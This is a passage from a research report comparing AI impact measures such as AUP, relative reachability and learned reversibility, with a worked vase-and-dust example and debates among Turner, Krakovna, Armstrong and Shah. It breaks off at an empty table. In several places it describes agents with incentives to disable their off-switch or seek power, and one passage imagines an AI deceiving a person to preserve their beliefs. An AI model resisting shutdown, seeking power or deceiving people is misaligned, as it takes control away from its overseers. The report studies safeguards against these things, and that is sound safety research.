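AUP caused fewer side effects than the agent with no penalty in all four tasks, and in two of them it also earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn. AUP did best on side effects in append-still-easy, the only task on which they had tuned the settings. They tested the agents on the same levels they had trained them on, with eight levels in each set, and the results varied noticeably between sets. In a second round of tests on append-still-easy, the same settings left just over half of the side effects.

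The Naive penalty uses variables that people chose, one per cell. In the three tasks where nothing moves by itself, counting changed cells comes close to measuring disturbed green cells, so it isn't surprising that the penalty worked. In append-spawn, yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, and the agent with the Naive penalty wandered without completing the task. This failure is at least partly due to the starting-state baseline, which AUP doesn't use, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learned variables. AUP also let the agent push crates around and put them back with little penalty, whereas the Naive penalty applied as soon as a crate moved.

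The random weighted sum is the better test of whether learning helped. It did clearly worse than the autoencoder in append-still-easy and prune-still-easy, which suggests that the learned variable captured some useful structure. Turner and colleagues are inconsistent about append-spawn. They first say the random sum did "extremely poorly" on this task, but then report that it removed 48% of the side effects, and later list the task as one where it worked well. If the later statements are right, an arbitrary combination of pixels gave most of the benefit of a learned variable in the most complex of the four tasks.

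### Why a single number could work

Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP succeeds in SafeLife because destroying a green pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve. Protecting the agent's ability to pursue almost any one goal would then protect its ability to pursue many others. The success can't be due to a learned representation with a variable for everything worth protecting, because a single number can't represent every green pattern in a level separately.

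They also prove a result about actions that are easy to undo. Suppose the agent can get from each of two states to the other in at most k steps. From the worse state, it can spend k steps traveling to the better one, collect nothing on the way, and then do as well as if it had started there. For any reward between 0 and 1 per step, the best achievable totals from the two states therefore differ by at most:

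(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

γ is again the discount for delay. In SafeLife it was 0.97, so the limit is 1 when k is 1, about 8.8 when k is 10, and never more than about 33. The limit holds for any auxiliary reward in that range, even a meaningless one, which explains why AUP allowed the agent to move crates.

The result gives only an upper bound on the penalty, so it guarantees that AUP penalizes reversible actions lightly, but not that it penalizes irreversible ones heavily. If the encoder outputs the same number whether a green pattern is alive or dead, and the pattern affects nothing else that the number depends on, the agent can destroy the pattern without penalty.

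More detailed representations did not solve this. Turner and colleagues tried encoders that output 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and combined these numbers with random weights into a reward. They tested the encoders on sets of 8, 16 or 32 levels and on a new level for every episode. In most of these settings, more numbers led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder for the value network to learn. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of levels. With only one number, the agent's reward fell as well, and the researchers speculate that one number could not encode so much variety. Still, for each number of levels, even the worst version of AUP caused fewer side effects than the agent with no penalty. When every episode had a new level, 16 numbers greatly reduced side effects without reducing reward. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one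 gave worse results, which surprised the researchers because additional rewards had helped in the toy worlds.

The researchers used the learned variable only in training. To judge the agent's behavior, they counted green cells, a variable they had chosen themselves. An agent that protected the yellow cells and wiped out the green ones would have failed the test, although nothing in the rules of the game makes green cells more valuable. SafeLife shows that a penalty based on a learned variable can protect something people care about even if the penalty doesn't specify it, but the researchers had to specify it in their test to find this out.

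### Learning what cannot be undone

An agent can learn reversibility directly, without first learning variables and then working out which changes to them are reversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) do this by training a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. They take the pairs from recordings of an agent's behavior and shuffle each pair. The correct answers come from the recordings' timestamps, so nobody has to label anything as broken or intact.

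*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the reasoning with a glass and a rubber ball. When a glass falls off a table and shatters, the picture of it whole always comes before the picture of it in pieces. A rubber ball bounces back up, so its two pictures can occur in either order and the network can only guess which came first. If the network's confidence about the order exceeds a chosen threshold, the system treats the change as irreversible. It can then either give the agent a fixed penalty or use a filter to reject the action and make the agent choose again.

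In a simple test of the learned penalty, the agent had to reach a goal and could take a shortcut over grass, which turned brown wherever it walked. An ordinary agent tended to take the shortcut, while one with the penalty stayed on the path. The filter's most striking result was in Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a threshold of 0.4, an agent that otherwise acted at random kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard agents scored under 3,000. Cartpole is an unusually favorable case because the only possible failure, the pole falling over, is also the irreversible event.

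Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, is harder. A box pushed into a corner is stuck permanently. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, and some reversible ones are hard to recognize. In one of Ferret's examples, undoing a single push takes 17 actions. About half of all levels require an irreversible move, so a filter that blocked every such move would make those levels impossible to finish. An agent with the penalty got stuck less often than one without it and still solved virtually all the levels, so it made irreversible moves when it had to.

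The order of events is only a proxy for reversibility, and it depends on what the recordings contain. If a household robot works only in the mornings, its recordings will show the curtains closed and later open, but never the reverse. The network could then learn that opening the curtains is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the network may also misjudge changes that take a long time to reverse, because it compares only events within a fixed window of time, and that a single threshold for all situations needs retuning in each new environment. The paper's own method keeps a running estimate of whether the agent can return to a state within a set number of steps, and adds a way to roll back mistakes.

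Reversibility also doesn't measure how bad a change is. A fixed penalty for irreversible changes is the same for cracking an egg as for breaking a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), where they tested a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way and lost the bonus whichever way it pushed, so it took the fastest route, which left the box stuck in a corner. An agent with a bonus for being able to carry out possible future tasks pushed the box to the side instead, because some of those tasks involved moving the box. A learned approximation of this bonus avoided side effects less reliably than the exact version.

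### Penalties in a latent space

The most direct form of the proposal would not use values or reversibility at all. The internal variables of a learned model are called latent variables, and their possible values make up a latent space. Let ẑ(a) be the latent state that the model predicts after action a, and ẑ(∅) the one it predicts after doing nothing. The penalty would be the distance between them:

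R = ‖ ẑ(a) − ẑ(∅) ‖

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 uses such a penalty to limit side effects. Most recent methods still compare values, as AUP does. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes an action when its imagined value is lower than that of doing nothing, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces AUP's learned values with other scoring functions.

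Researchers have nevertheless built the parts that a latent penalty would need, though their aim was to improve prediction and planning. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits each change in the latent state into what would have happened anyway and what the action added. For a block on a slope, the first part comes from gravity and the second from the robot's push. The size of the second part is the penalty R for a single step.

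Their results also show that the baseline can be poor in an ordinary model. With a standard world model, the robot pushed a block to a target in 94% of attempts on a flat surface, but in only 32% when gravity kept pulling the block away. Adding many examples in which the robot did nothing didn't help. Training the model to separate the two parts raised success rates by an average of 13 percentage points across three tasks of this kind. A model that can't predict where the block would have slid without the robot would also attribute the wrong changes to the robot.

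*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) measures the effect of an action by running the same simulation twice from the same saved state, once with the action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. It then trains a model to predict the difference between the two latent futures. In one test world with four objects and three irrelevant variables, the first model had to assign each action to a single variable. The irrelevant variables had been correlated with the action in training, and the model chose one of them in every test case, so a penalty based on it would have penalized the agent for changes it didn't cause. When training included which variable had responded first, the model chose the right object 99.95% of the time.

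Resani and Shi also found that the predicted effect of an action could depend on physically irrelevant features of the scene, such as a pattern in the image. Their training reduced this dependence by 66% on one group of benchmarks. The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, so it is hard to apply in a real kitchen.

The closest systems in use for safety are latent safety filters, which override a robot's action if it would lead to a failure. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a classifier learns which latent states count as failures, such as a spill, and the system works out which other states make a failure unavoidable. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with a single image and treats all sufficiently similar latent states as failures. These filters use learned variables, but people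 still specify the failures. The filters can prevent a spill that would be very hard to define in a formula, but not a side effect that nobody has thought of.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a latent safety filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps, and that it fails when the latent state lacks the information relevant to safety. The same applies to R. If the encoder produces the same numbers whether the credit card is on the floor or under the fridge, the agent receives no penalty for kicking it under the fridge.

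Even a model that represents the right things may predict them badly in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes world models that make overly optimistic predictions in such situations, so a safety filter that relies on them misses new kinds of failure and sometimes known ones. This weakens the reply to the blacklist objection, because an agent that has just acquired a new ability has had little chance to learn that ability's effects.

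## The case for a measure that does not depend on variables

A written list and a learned representation can both lack a variable for the credit card under the fridge. Alex Turner, who proposed AUP, argued in 2018 that a good impact measure should not depend on such variables and should be "representation-agnostic". If an agent describes its surroundings in a new way but does the same things, with the same effects, it should calculate roughly the same impact. A count of changed objects fails this test because it depends on what the agent treats as one object.

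Turner also wanted measures to be value-agnostic, meaning that their definitions use no information about what people value. Designers want an impact measure mainly as protection in case an AI learns human values badly. If the measure relied on the same learned values, it would fail when they were wrong.

Turner credited AUP with both properties in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the paper that first proposed it. He argued that relative reachability depends on the representation, because it needs a description of states and a way to compare them. He has since noted on his list of properties that he no longer endorses grading measures by that list, but he kept the underlying idea and defended it at greater length in 2019.

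Armstrong and Levinstein had already looked for ways to do without a list of variables. They considered taking a large set of utility functions, which are formulas that score how good an outcome is, and penalizing the AI by the largest difference that knowing it was turned on makes to the expected score on any of them. They also imagined an ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of data from, say, fifty years later. The less data this reasoner needs to tell that the AI was on, the larger the penalty. A third idea was to compare the general shape of the probability distributions over future worlds with the AI on and with it off, using features such as their means, variances and peaks. However, they warned that an AI might match the shape while producing a world completely devoted to its goal.

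All of these proposals still depend on how someone chooses to describe the world. Somebody has to select the utility functions and decide what counts as a piece of data, and means and variances depend on how one measures the distance between worlds. AUP is closest to the proposal with many utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein's version estimates how well each utility function is likely to score, whereas AUP estimates how well the agent could make it score by trying.

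### Impact as a change in what agents can attain

Turner defines a bad impact as a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, and impact in general as any change in that ability. Making one paperclip leaves nearly every other goal as attainable as before, but turning the planet into paperclips would make many of them harder to achieve. Turner writes that impact "isn't about a list of variables", the positions of particles or the identities of objects.

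An action can change an agent's ability to pursue goals in two ways. It can use up time or resources that other goals would need, or it can make the agent better able to pursue many different goals, as gaining money or computing power does. Turner proves that an agent cannot change its ability to pursue its own goal without also changing its ability to pursue at least one other goal.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* avoids having to describe the world by defining goals over the agent's history of actions and observations. The agent predicts what it would observe if it acted as well as possible for a goal from now on, then scores the resulting history. It needs a model that predicts observations, but nobody has to tell it which objects exist or how similar two states are. However, the observations depend on the sensors, so a camera that shows dust gives the agent a different set of histories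 from one that doesn't.

The penalty also needs a unit. Turner proposes dividing it by the penalty for some tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. Turner and colleagues prove that, with such a unit, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the result. This solves the problem of units in Naiff and Goel's score, where a stock index could outweigh the rotation of Io. But the proof covers only changes in how the rewards are measured, not the effect of describing the world in more detail.

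Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) made the case again without formulas in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who has no idea what anything is made of, but can still go about their day, as to someone who knows about atoms. If something jumbled stars that nobody can ever reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us.

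Turner also describes a person who reads a physics book and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. At first, this person no longer knows what is a big deal, which Turner attributes to their having lost track of what is worth attaining. Once they accept that valuable things can be made of parts, their sense of impact returns to normal, although they still believe in the particles.

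These examples are good evidence about how people judge impact, but they all involve someone who already has goals. Turner accepts that the description matters to some extent. It can't treat everything as a single state, and it must let people represent what they care about.

A commenter on Turner's post, riceissa, objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to calculate impact in this sense. Turner replied that the theory only describes why people find things impactful, and that designers could build something else. John Wentworth raised a related difficulty. People's goals are about variables in their own models of the world, and some of these variables correspond to nothing real. Someone who believes in ghosts, for example, may care a lot about whether the ghosts are happy. An AI could preserve this person's expectation of happy ghosts by deceiving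 the person, but it's unclear what preserving the ghosts' actual happiness would mean. Turner agreed that the formulas were not ready to serve as an AI's explicit objective.

AUP avoids these problems by replacing people's goals with a set of auxiliary goals, and people's ability to achieve their goals with the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary ones. The thought experiments support the theory as it was before these substitutions, so they don't show that a penalty based on, say, random auxiliary goals gives the same score however one describes the world.

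### Which descriptions have to agree

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, pointed out that an impact measure can't give the same score under every possible description unless that score is always zero. This is because one possible description puts all observations into a single group, which makes every score zero.

Krakovna's solution is to compare only descriptions that are consistent with the true reward, the reward function that captures what people actually want. A description is consistent if it never puts microstates with different true rewards in the same group. If people want the vase whole but don't care about its color, a consistent description can ignore the color but can't group the whole vase with the shards. A measure is representation-invariant in Krakovna's sense if it gives the same score under every consistent description.

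The coarsest consistent description groups together states with equal true rewards. Suppose the designers define AUP's auxiliary goals over this description, and one goal rewards having a vase in the room. If they later refine the description to distinguish green vases from blue ones, the goal still rewards both equally, so the penalty doesn't change.

Now suppose they start with the finer description and give each of its groups a random reward. Some random goals will reward a green vase much more than a blue one. Painting the vase changes how well the agent can achieve those goals, so AUP penalizes the agent for something nobody minds. The finer description is still consistent with the true reward, but AUP gives a different score.

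Relative reachability has the same problem if it counts single states, because splitting a group changes which states it counts. Krakovna suggests counting sets of states instead. In the finer description, the agent can then check whether it can reach the set "green vase or blue vase", which is equivalent to "vase" in the coarser description. With this change, both AUP and relative reachability are representation-invariant, but only if the designers define the goals or sets over the coarsest consistent description.

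Turner's condition that a description must represent what people care about is therefore too weak for AUP with random goals, because it rules out descriptions with too little detail but not those with too much. Giving the agent only the coarsest description doesn't solve the problem either. That description can group a vase on a table with a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt, because both may have the same reward at this moment. An agent with only that description could not predict the fall. The agent has to define its goals over the coarse groups but use finer ones to make predictions.

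### A vase and some dust

This example, original to this report, shows how large the difference can be. A robot stands in a room with a vase and a layer of fine dust. It can knock the vase over with its arm without stirring the dust. It can also walk across the room by any of nine routes, each leaving a different pattern in the dust. Nobody can mend the vase, and the first walk permanently fixes the pattern of the dust. People care about the vase but not the dust.

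The baseline is doing nothing, which leaves every option open. We compare two actions, walking across the room and breaking the vase.

If the description records only the vase, there are two states, intact and broken. Walking doesn't change the vase, so the robot can still reach both states and the relative reachability score is 0. After breaking the vase, the robot can reach only one, so the score is 0.5.

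If the description also records the dust, there are 2 × 10 = 20 states, since the dust is either undisturbed or in one of nine patterns. After walking, the robot can reach only the two states with the pattern it made, so it has lost 18 of 20 and scores 0.9. After breaking the vase, it can still reach ten states, one for each condition of the dust, and scores 0.5. Relative reachability now rates walking as worse than breaking the vase.

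For AUP, let each auxiliary goal give every state an independent random reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. There is no discounting, and we measure success by the average reward per step over a long time. The best the robot can do for any goal is to go to the highest-rewarded state within reach and stay there. With n states in reach, the expected value of the highest reward is:

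E[highest of n rewards] = n / (n + 1)

In the coarse description, the robot can expect to attain a reward of 2/3 whether it does nothing or walks, so the loss from walking is zero. After it breaks the vase, only one state remains, with an expected reward of 1/2, so the loss is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

In the detailed description, the robot can expect 20/21 if it does nothing. The losses are:

Walking: 20/21 − 2/3 = 2/7 ≈ 0.286

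Breaking the vase: 20/21 − 10/11 = 10/231 ≈ 0.043

Neither action adds any options, so these losses equal the absolute changes that AUP penalizes. The table compares them with two versions that use "vase intact" and "vase broken" directly.

| Measure | Description | Walking | Breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, single states | Vase only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, single states | Vase and dust | 0.9 | 0.5 |
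| AUP, random reward for each state | Vase only | 0 | 0.167 |
| AUP, random reward for each state | Vase and dust | 0.286 | 0.043 |
| Relative reachability, the two sets "intact" and "broken" | Either | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUP, a single goal with reward 1 for "vase intact" | Either | 0 | 1 |

With random goals and the detailed description, the penalty for walking across the room is 6.6 times the penalty for breaking the vase. Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't change this ratio. If the weight is low enough that the robot will walk across the room for some small gain, the robot will also break the vase for less than a sixth of that gain.

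Describing the dust in more detail makes the error worse. With one possible pattern of dust, walking and breaking the vase score the same, and with two or more, walking scores higher. With a million patterns, the loss from walking is close to 1/3, while the loss from breaking the vase is about 1/2,000,000. Krakovna expected something like this in the real world, where random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

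Having relative reachability count sets of states helps only if somebody chooses the right sets. If it counts every possible set of the 20 states, walking makes about a quarter of the sets unreachable, while breaking the vase makes only about one in a thousand unreachable. Counting only the goal of keeping the vase intact ranks the two actions correctly in both descriptions, but the designers had to know that the vase mattered to choose that goal.

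### The reply from power

Turner expected most random goals to have nothing to do with what people want, but *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests that the content of the auxiliary goals may hardly matter, because forms of power such as money, energy and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. An agent that gains or loses a lot of power would therefore change its ability to pursue random goals as well as sensible ones, and AUP would penalize it either way.

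Turner and colleagues found some support for this in five small grid worlds, each of which gave the agent an incentive to do something undesirable, such as push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. The version of AUP that planned ahead behaved well in all five, even though its auxiliary goals were random rewards for each state. A simpler version needed only five random goals to do well in the worlds it could handle. They argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

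However, these grid worlds contain little besides the agent and the object that the test is about, and no irrelevant details such as dust. A random reward for each state therefore depends largely on things the researchers included because they mattered. The experiment shows that random goals can work with a suitable description, but not how well they would work with an unsuitable one.

The results also do not show that measures based on goals work better than measures based on states. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to its penalizing only losses. They expect that it would pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains as well.

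Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove a formal version of the claim about power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They show that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal behavior tend toward power, and they say that these symmetries exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. Power here is roughly the average value an agent can attain across possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for its current state.

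This average depends on the description too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that "most" reward functions in this work means most ways of permuting the rewards among the states. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise draws random goals from a distribution that permuting the outcomes does not change. Both definitions start from a given set of states or outcomes. If each pattern of dust is a separate state, the permutations give each pattern its own reward, just as they do for the vase.

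Turner's later work shows how much this can matter. In one small maze, when every position had its own reward, he could guarantee that at least half of all permuted goals favored the path with more options. When the reward depended only on the shape drawn at a position, the guarantee rose to two-thirds. When goals could depend on the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, the tendency to seek power disappeared. Such goals can reward any sequence of actions, so as many of them favor dying as surviving. Turner answers that the goals people give to agents are much more structured. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that real agents will seek power, but it means giving up the idea that any random set of goals is adequate.

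### What the dust example leaves standing

As Turner says, the random goals in the dust example all depend on power. On average, the robot achieves them less well when it has fewer states to choose from. But power over the dust counts in the same way as power over the vase, and the detailed description contains more power over the dust.

The example assumed that the robot could choose the dust pattern. Suppose instead that it can't, and that each of the nine patterns is equally likely when it walks. In the detailed description, the expected AUP losses are then about 0.10 for walking and 0.14 for breaking the vase, so AUP correctly ranks breaking the vase as worse. Some goals would give a high reward for one particular pattern, but the robot could never be sure of getting it, so it loses less when the dust settles into another. These figures hardly change with a million patterns. Relative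 reachability still wrongly ranks walking as worse, with scores of about 0.19 for walking and 0.10 for breaking the vase.

So AUP is less sensitive to useless detail than relative reachability, as long as the agent can't control the detail. This supports Turner's case, because an ordinary household robot can't arrange air molecules as it likes. But a much more capable agent might be able to control many things that people don't care about, and the original version of the example would then apply. Turner expects AUP to work better with more intelligent agents, since they would understand how their abilities to pursue different goals are connected. The example suggests that greater ability could also make AUP work worse.

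The room also offers no way to gain a lot of power, which is what Turner most wants to penalize. We can add one by supposing that somebody is about to switch the robot off and that the robot can disable the switch. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent that has been shut down scores zero on every goal, so disabling the switch raises what the robot can expect to attain from 0 to 2/3 in the coarse description and from 0 to 20/21 in the detailed one. Both penalties are far larger than those for walking or for breaking the vase. The exact penalty depends on the description, but disabling the switch is the most serious of the three actions under either one.

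This result depends on the rule that every goal is worth zero after shutdown. If being off were just another state with its own random reward, the difference would be smaller. Still, the rule is easy to state, and it doesn't require the designers to decide whether dust matters.

Turner also considers using a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on. This gives the same scores in both descriptions of the room, and it penalizes disabling the switch. But it assigns no penalty to breaking the vase, because the robot stays on either way. It would also assign no penalty to an agent that became very rich without changing its chance of staying on.

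If the aim is only to stop an agent from resisting shutdown or taking over, rating a footprint in dust as a bigger impact than a broken vase may be an acceptable mistake. The penalty's weight would have to be low enough to allow ordinary work and high enough to prevent large gains in power. Designers who also want to protect the vase need auxiliary goals that the dust doesn't affect, and they must decide which differences matter to people before they can choose those goals.

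## The case that useful variables already carry human values

Some researchers think the problem in the dusty room affects every impact measure. In their view, variables give useful scores only if they already reflect the distinctions people care about, so choosing good variables requires some knowledge of human values. If they are right, Turner's aim of a value-agnostic measure cannot be achieved.

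### Irrelevant factors

In 2019, Krakovna put irrelevant factors at the top of a list of worries about impact measures. An agent working in the real world gives off heat and moves countless air molecules. In a measure that treats all changes alike, these would probably outweigh the changes people care about.

An agent's limited senses filter out some irrelevant details. A household robot with an ordinary camera can't see air molecules, so two rooms that differ only in their air look the same to it, as they do to us. But the robot can't see a poisonous gas either. A gas sensor would let it detect the danger, but would also add harmless cooking fumes to its description of the room. Krakovna doubted that designers could filter out irrelevant factors automatically, and thought it might be impossible to build a measure that is both useful and truly value-agnostic.

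Turner replied that AUP's real-world goals would be about observations, so different arrangements of air molecules would not by themselves change what the agent does. But once the robot has the gas sensor, its observations also include the cooking fumes.

Krakovna was less worried about chaos. In a chaotic world every action is irreversible, even doing nothing, because each choice leads to a future whose exact states never occur in the others. But a goal such as "there is a vase in the room" makes sense in all these futures, and breaking the vase makes that goal harder to achieve in every one. So chaos should not be a serious problem with a good set of goals, and the hard part is finding goals that irrelevant factors don't dominate.

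Another participant in the same discussion thought that an impact measure would need a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good different worlds are. A computer that changes the flow of traffic through a city also changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. Designers would probably need about as much human input to get a suitable representation as to teach the AI human values. They could then use those values directly instead of an impact measure. The participant called this an impression, not a settled belief.

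### Objective, safe and useful

In March 2019, Rohin Shah, then a researcher at UC Berkeley, described the difficulty as a conflict between three aims. Researchers want an impact measure to be objective, meaning value-agnostic, and safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe, but they also want the AI to remain useful. Shah thought that impact measures clearly aimed for objectivity and safety but usually did little to address usefulness, and he expected a strong tradeoff between the first two aims and the third.

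Any two of these aims are easy to satisfy together. A penalty so heavy that the agent never moves is objective and safe, and having no penalty is objective and leaves the agent as useful as before. An agent that knew exactly what people value could be safe and useful, but its measure would not be objective. The three aims also conflict in less extreme cases, such as the dust example. Random goals are objective, but with the detailed description, any weight heavy enough to protect the vase also stops the robot from crossing the room.

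Turner suggested, with low confidence, that designers might face a similar choice and have to pick two of three things: an agent that can have large effects, a measure that needs no ontology (the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world), and very few assumptions about values. AUP would give up the large effects. Turner also thought an agent with a suitable ontology might be able to do a lot of good and avoid catastrophes without knowing much about human preferences.

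Shah's version doesn't treat the ontology as a separate component. Separating it makes sense only if designers can choose an ontology without putting values into it, and Stuart Armstrong argued that they can't.

### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that has to wade through a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different mix of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

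Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they care only about having roughly that much water, it can dip the bucket back into the pool. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of difficult work, and recovering the same molecules is impossible. In Armstrong's example, the bucket may hold ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or the water from the last bath that the speaker's "adored husband" took before he died.

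The robot must be able to kick a bucket when nobody minds and there is something to gain. Nearly everything we do is irreversible for somebody who cares about the right details, so an agent that avoided any action with a large irreversible effect on some possible goal would never act.

Changing the penalty's weight, μ, can't solve this. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 in reward by going round the bucket. The penalty μR for kicking the bucket has to be below 0.1 if it holds ordinary water and above 0.1 if it holds the husband's bath water. A value-agnostic measure gives the same R for both, since the physical change is the same, so no single μ can produce the right behavior in both cases.

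Krakovna connected this to the invariance analysis. A value-agnostic measure has no access to the true reward, so its designers can't be sure their description is consistent with that reward. If the description puts the two kinds of water in the same group, the robot can't treat them differently. Armstrong called this an excellent summary.

Commenters on the post looked for a neutral way to tell the buckets apart. Michael Cohen suggested that most goals don't depend on which atoms are in a bucket, only on what it would cost to replace the contents. If so, AUP would, without any information about human preferences, penalize spilling an expensive mixture more than a cheap one. This could work for the industrial water. But hardly any goals depend on the bath water, so AUP would penalize spilling it only lightly, even though nobody could replace it.

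Donald Hobson proposed comparing only quantities that help to predict the future, such as a system's total energy or the level of radiation in the air. An action would be reversible if the robot could bring these quantities back to roughly what they would have been without it. Spilling the bucket's water and refilling it from the pool would fail this test if the wrong balance of salts would make a nuclear reactor explode. Armstrong answered that people's idea of "acceptably similar" doesn't match such physical measures. Someone who needs only some kind of liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, but the widowed speaker would accept no change.

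Hobson replied that people see a difference as bigger when it will have important consequences later, and suggested a simpler rule that the robot should not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. Under this rule, the robot could shuffle a pack of cards that was already well shuffled, but could not twitch its elbow in just the way that would cause a hurricane. The rule protects the reactor but not the bath water, because spilling the water releases no unusual amount of energy.

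Another commenter applied the argument to the choice of variables. If a system doesn't track salt, nobody can tell it to care about salt. By making some preferences impossible to express, designers have already chosen among preferences, even if they think they are only describing the world. Armstrong agreed that this was the argument.

### Two replies

Krakovna accepts most of this but doesn't think it defeats impact measures. Krakovna says the measure can depend on human values, as long as designers need less information about human preferences to build it than they would to teach an AI human values in general. If the robot had to reach a fire at the other end of the pool, designers could lower the weight μ so that the urgent task justified more damage. But μ applies to everything the robot does on the way, so changing it can't protect one bucket more than another. To do that, Krakovna would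 give different weights to the states or goals that the measure counts.

Armstrong then declared "full agreement". An impact measure needs some human preferences to handle cases like the bucket, but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Krakovna had doubts about the bucket example but still thought it probably impossible for a measure to be both value-agnostic and useful. Preferences could enter through the representation, the weights on different options, or both. Krakovna was not certain that bringing in preferences this way would be easier than learning human values in general. Even if it weren't, a reward with a separate part for low impact could be easier for people to interpret than a single learned reward.

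Turner rejects Armstrong's framing of the problem. In the comments on the bucket post, Turner agreed that it is very hard to look at the world and infer what would leave people minimally affected, but said that AUP was never meant to do that. It is meant to stop an agent from taking power from us, so that we can still get it to do what we want. By comparison, an agent that goes around an ordinary bucket wastes only a little time.

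The bucket argument does little to weaken AUP as a defense against takeovers, because neither bucket gives the robot much power, and preventing catastrophes is an easier standard to meet than avoiding every bad side effect. But another participant in the 2019 discussion pointed out that if an AI is safe only because of AUP, and AUP prevents only catastrophes, people can't safely use the AI for ordinary work such as inventing a better widget. They would have to keep it for projects important enough to justify considerable damage short of a catastrophe.

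### Can an agent learn what things mean?

Krakovna's reply depends on how much human input the weights require. This question came up in comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post that Krakovna published under the name Vika. Koen Holtman, who had also worked on measures of lost options, doubted that such methods could produce morally acceptable behavior in complex environments without "semantic structure". Semantic structure is information about what things are and what they mean to people, such as which shapes on a road are cats and which are pigeons.

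Turner thought that a clean solution to the problem of catastrophes would not need semantic structure. Without one, Turner thought, it was hopeless to try to make a superhuman agent avoid smaller harms, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. Turner also cited the SafeLife experiments as evidence that designers could make substantial progress towards avoiding these smaller harms without explicitly supplying semantic structure.

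Krakovna wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible, but agreed that designers would probably need some. An agent might learn some of this structure without explicit human input by observing how people have arranged the world. Designers could then use what it had learned to set the weights, giving more importance to states in which cats and pigeons are alive.

Holtman replied that designers would still have to write some measure of impact into the agent's reward. They might define bad impact as whatever makes the owner press a "do not like" button. That definition is only one bit long, but it draws on everything the owner knows about cats, pigeons and vases. Similarly, Holtman thought that a rule against the world becoming too different from how it is now contains little information in a toy world but a huge amount in the real one, because people have already shaped the real world.

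Krakovna and Holtman disagreed more about what counts as human input than about what an agent can learn. An agent can learn from a tidy room without anyone labeling a vase or answering a question, but the information still comes from the people who kept the room tidy.

### Preferences in the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm called reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), which tries to infer people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. For example, if a robot arrives in a room where people have been living and finds fragile vases intact, people have probably been walking round them.

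It begins with features that people have written down, such as the number of broken vases. The person who lived in the room, Alice, is assumed to have a reward that adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the list of feature values in state s and θ is the list of weights. The robot knows f and how actions change the world, but not θ. It assumes that Alice usually picks the actions that bring her more reward, and makes more mistakes when the difference is small. For any candidate weights, it can then calculate the probability of the state it sees, s₀, by adding up every past that could have led there:

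p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

The algorithm looks for the weights that best explain s₀, with a preference for moderate values.

How much a robot can learn about Alice's preferences from an unbroken vase depends on how many chances she had to break it. Suppose, as a simplified case, that she crossed the room once and had two equally fast routes, one of them through the vase. If breaking it would reduce her reward by c, she goes around it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ). The probability is 50% if she doesn't care (c = 0) and about 95% if c = 3, so a single crossing is weak evidence. After ten separate crossings, the chance that the vase is still whole is about 0.1% if she doesn't care and 62% if c = 3. If neither route goes near the vase, it stays whole whatever she wants, and the robot learns nothing from it.

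Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds. In most of them, the robot had instructions to go to a purple door, but they left out something Alice cared about. The robot added the inferred reward to the instructed one, with a weight the researchers tuned. They compared RLSP with a penalty for any change in the features and with relative reachability.

| Test | Desired behavior | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
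|---|---|---|---|---|
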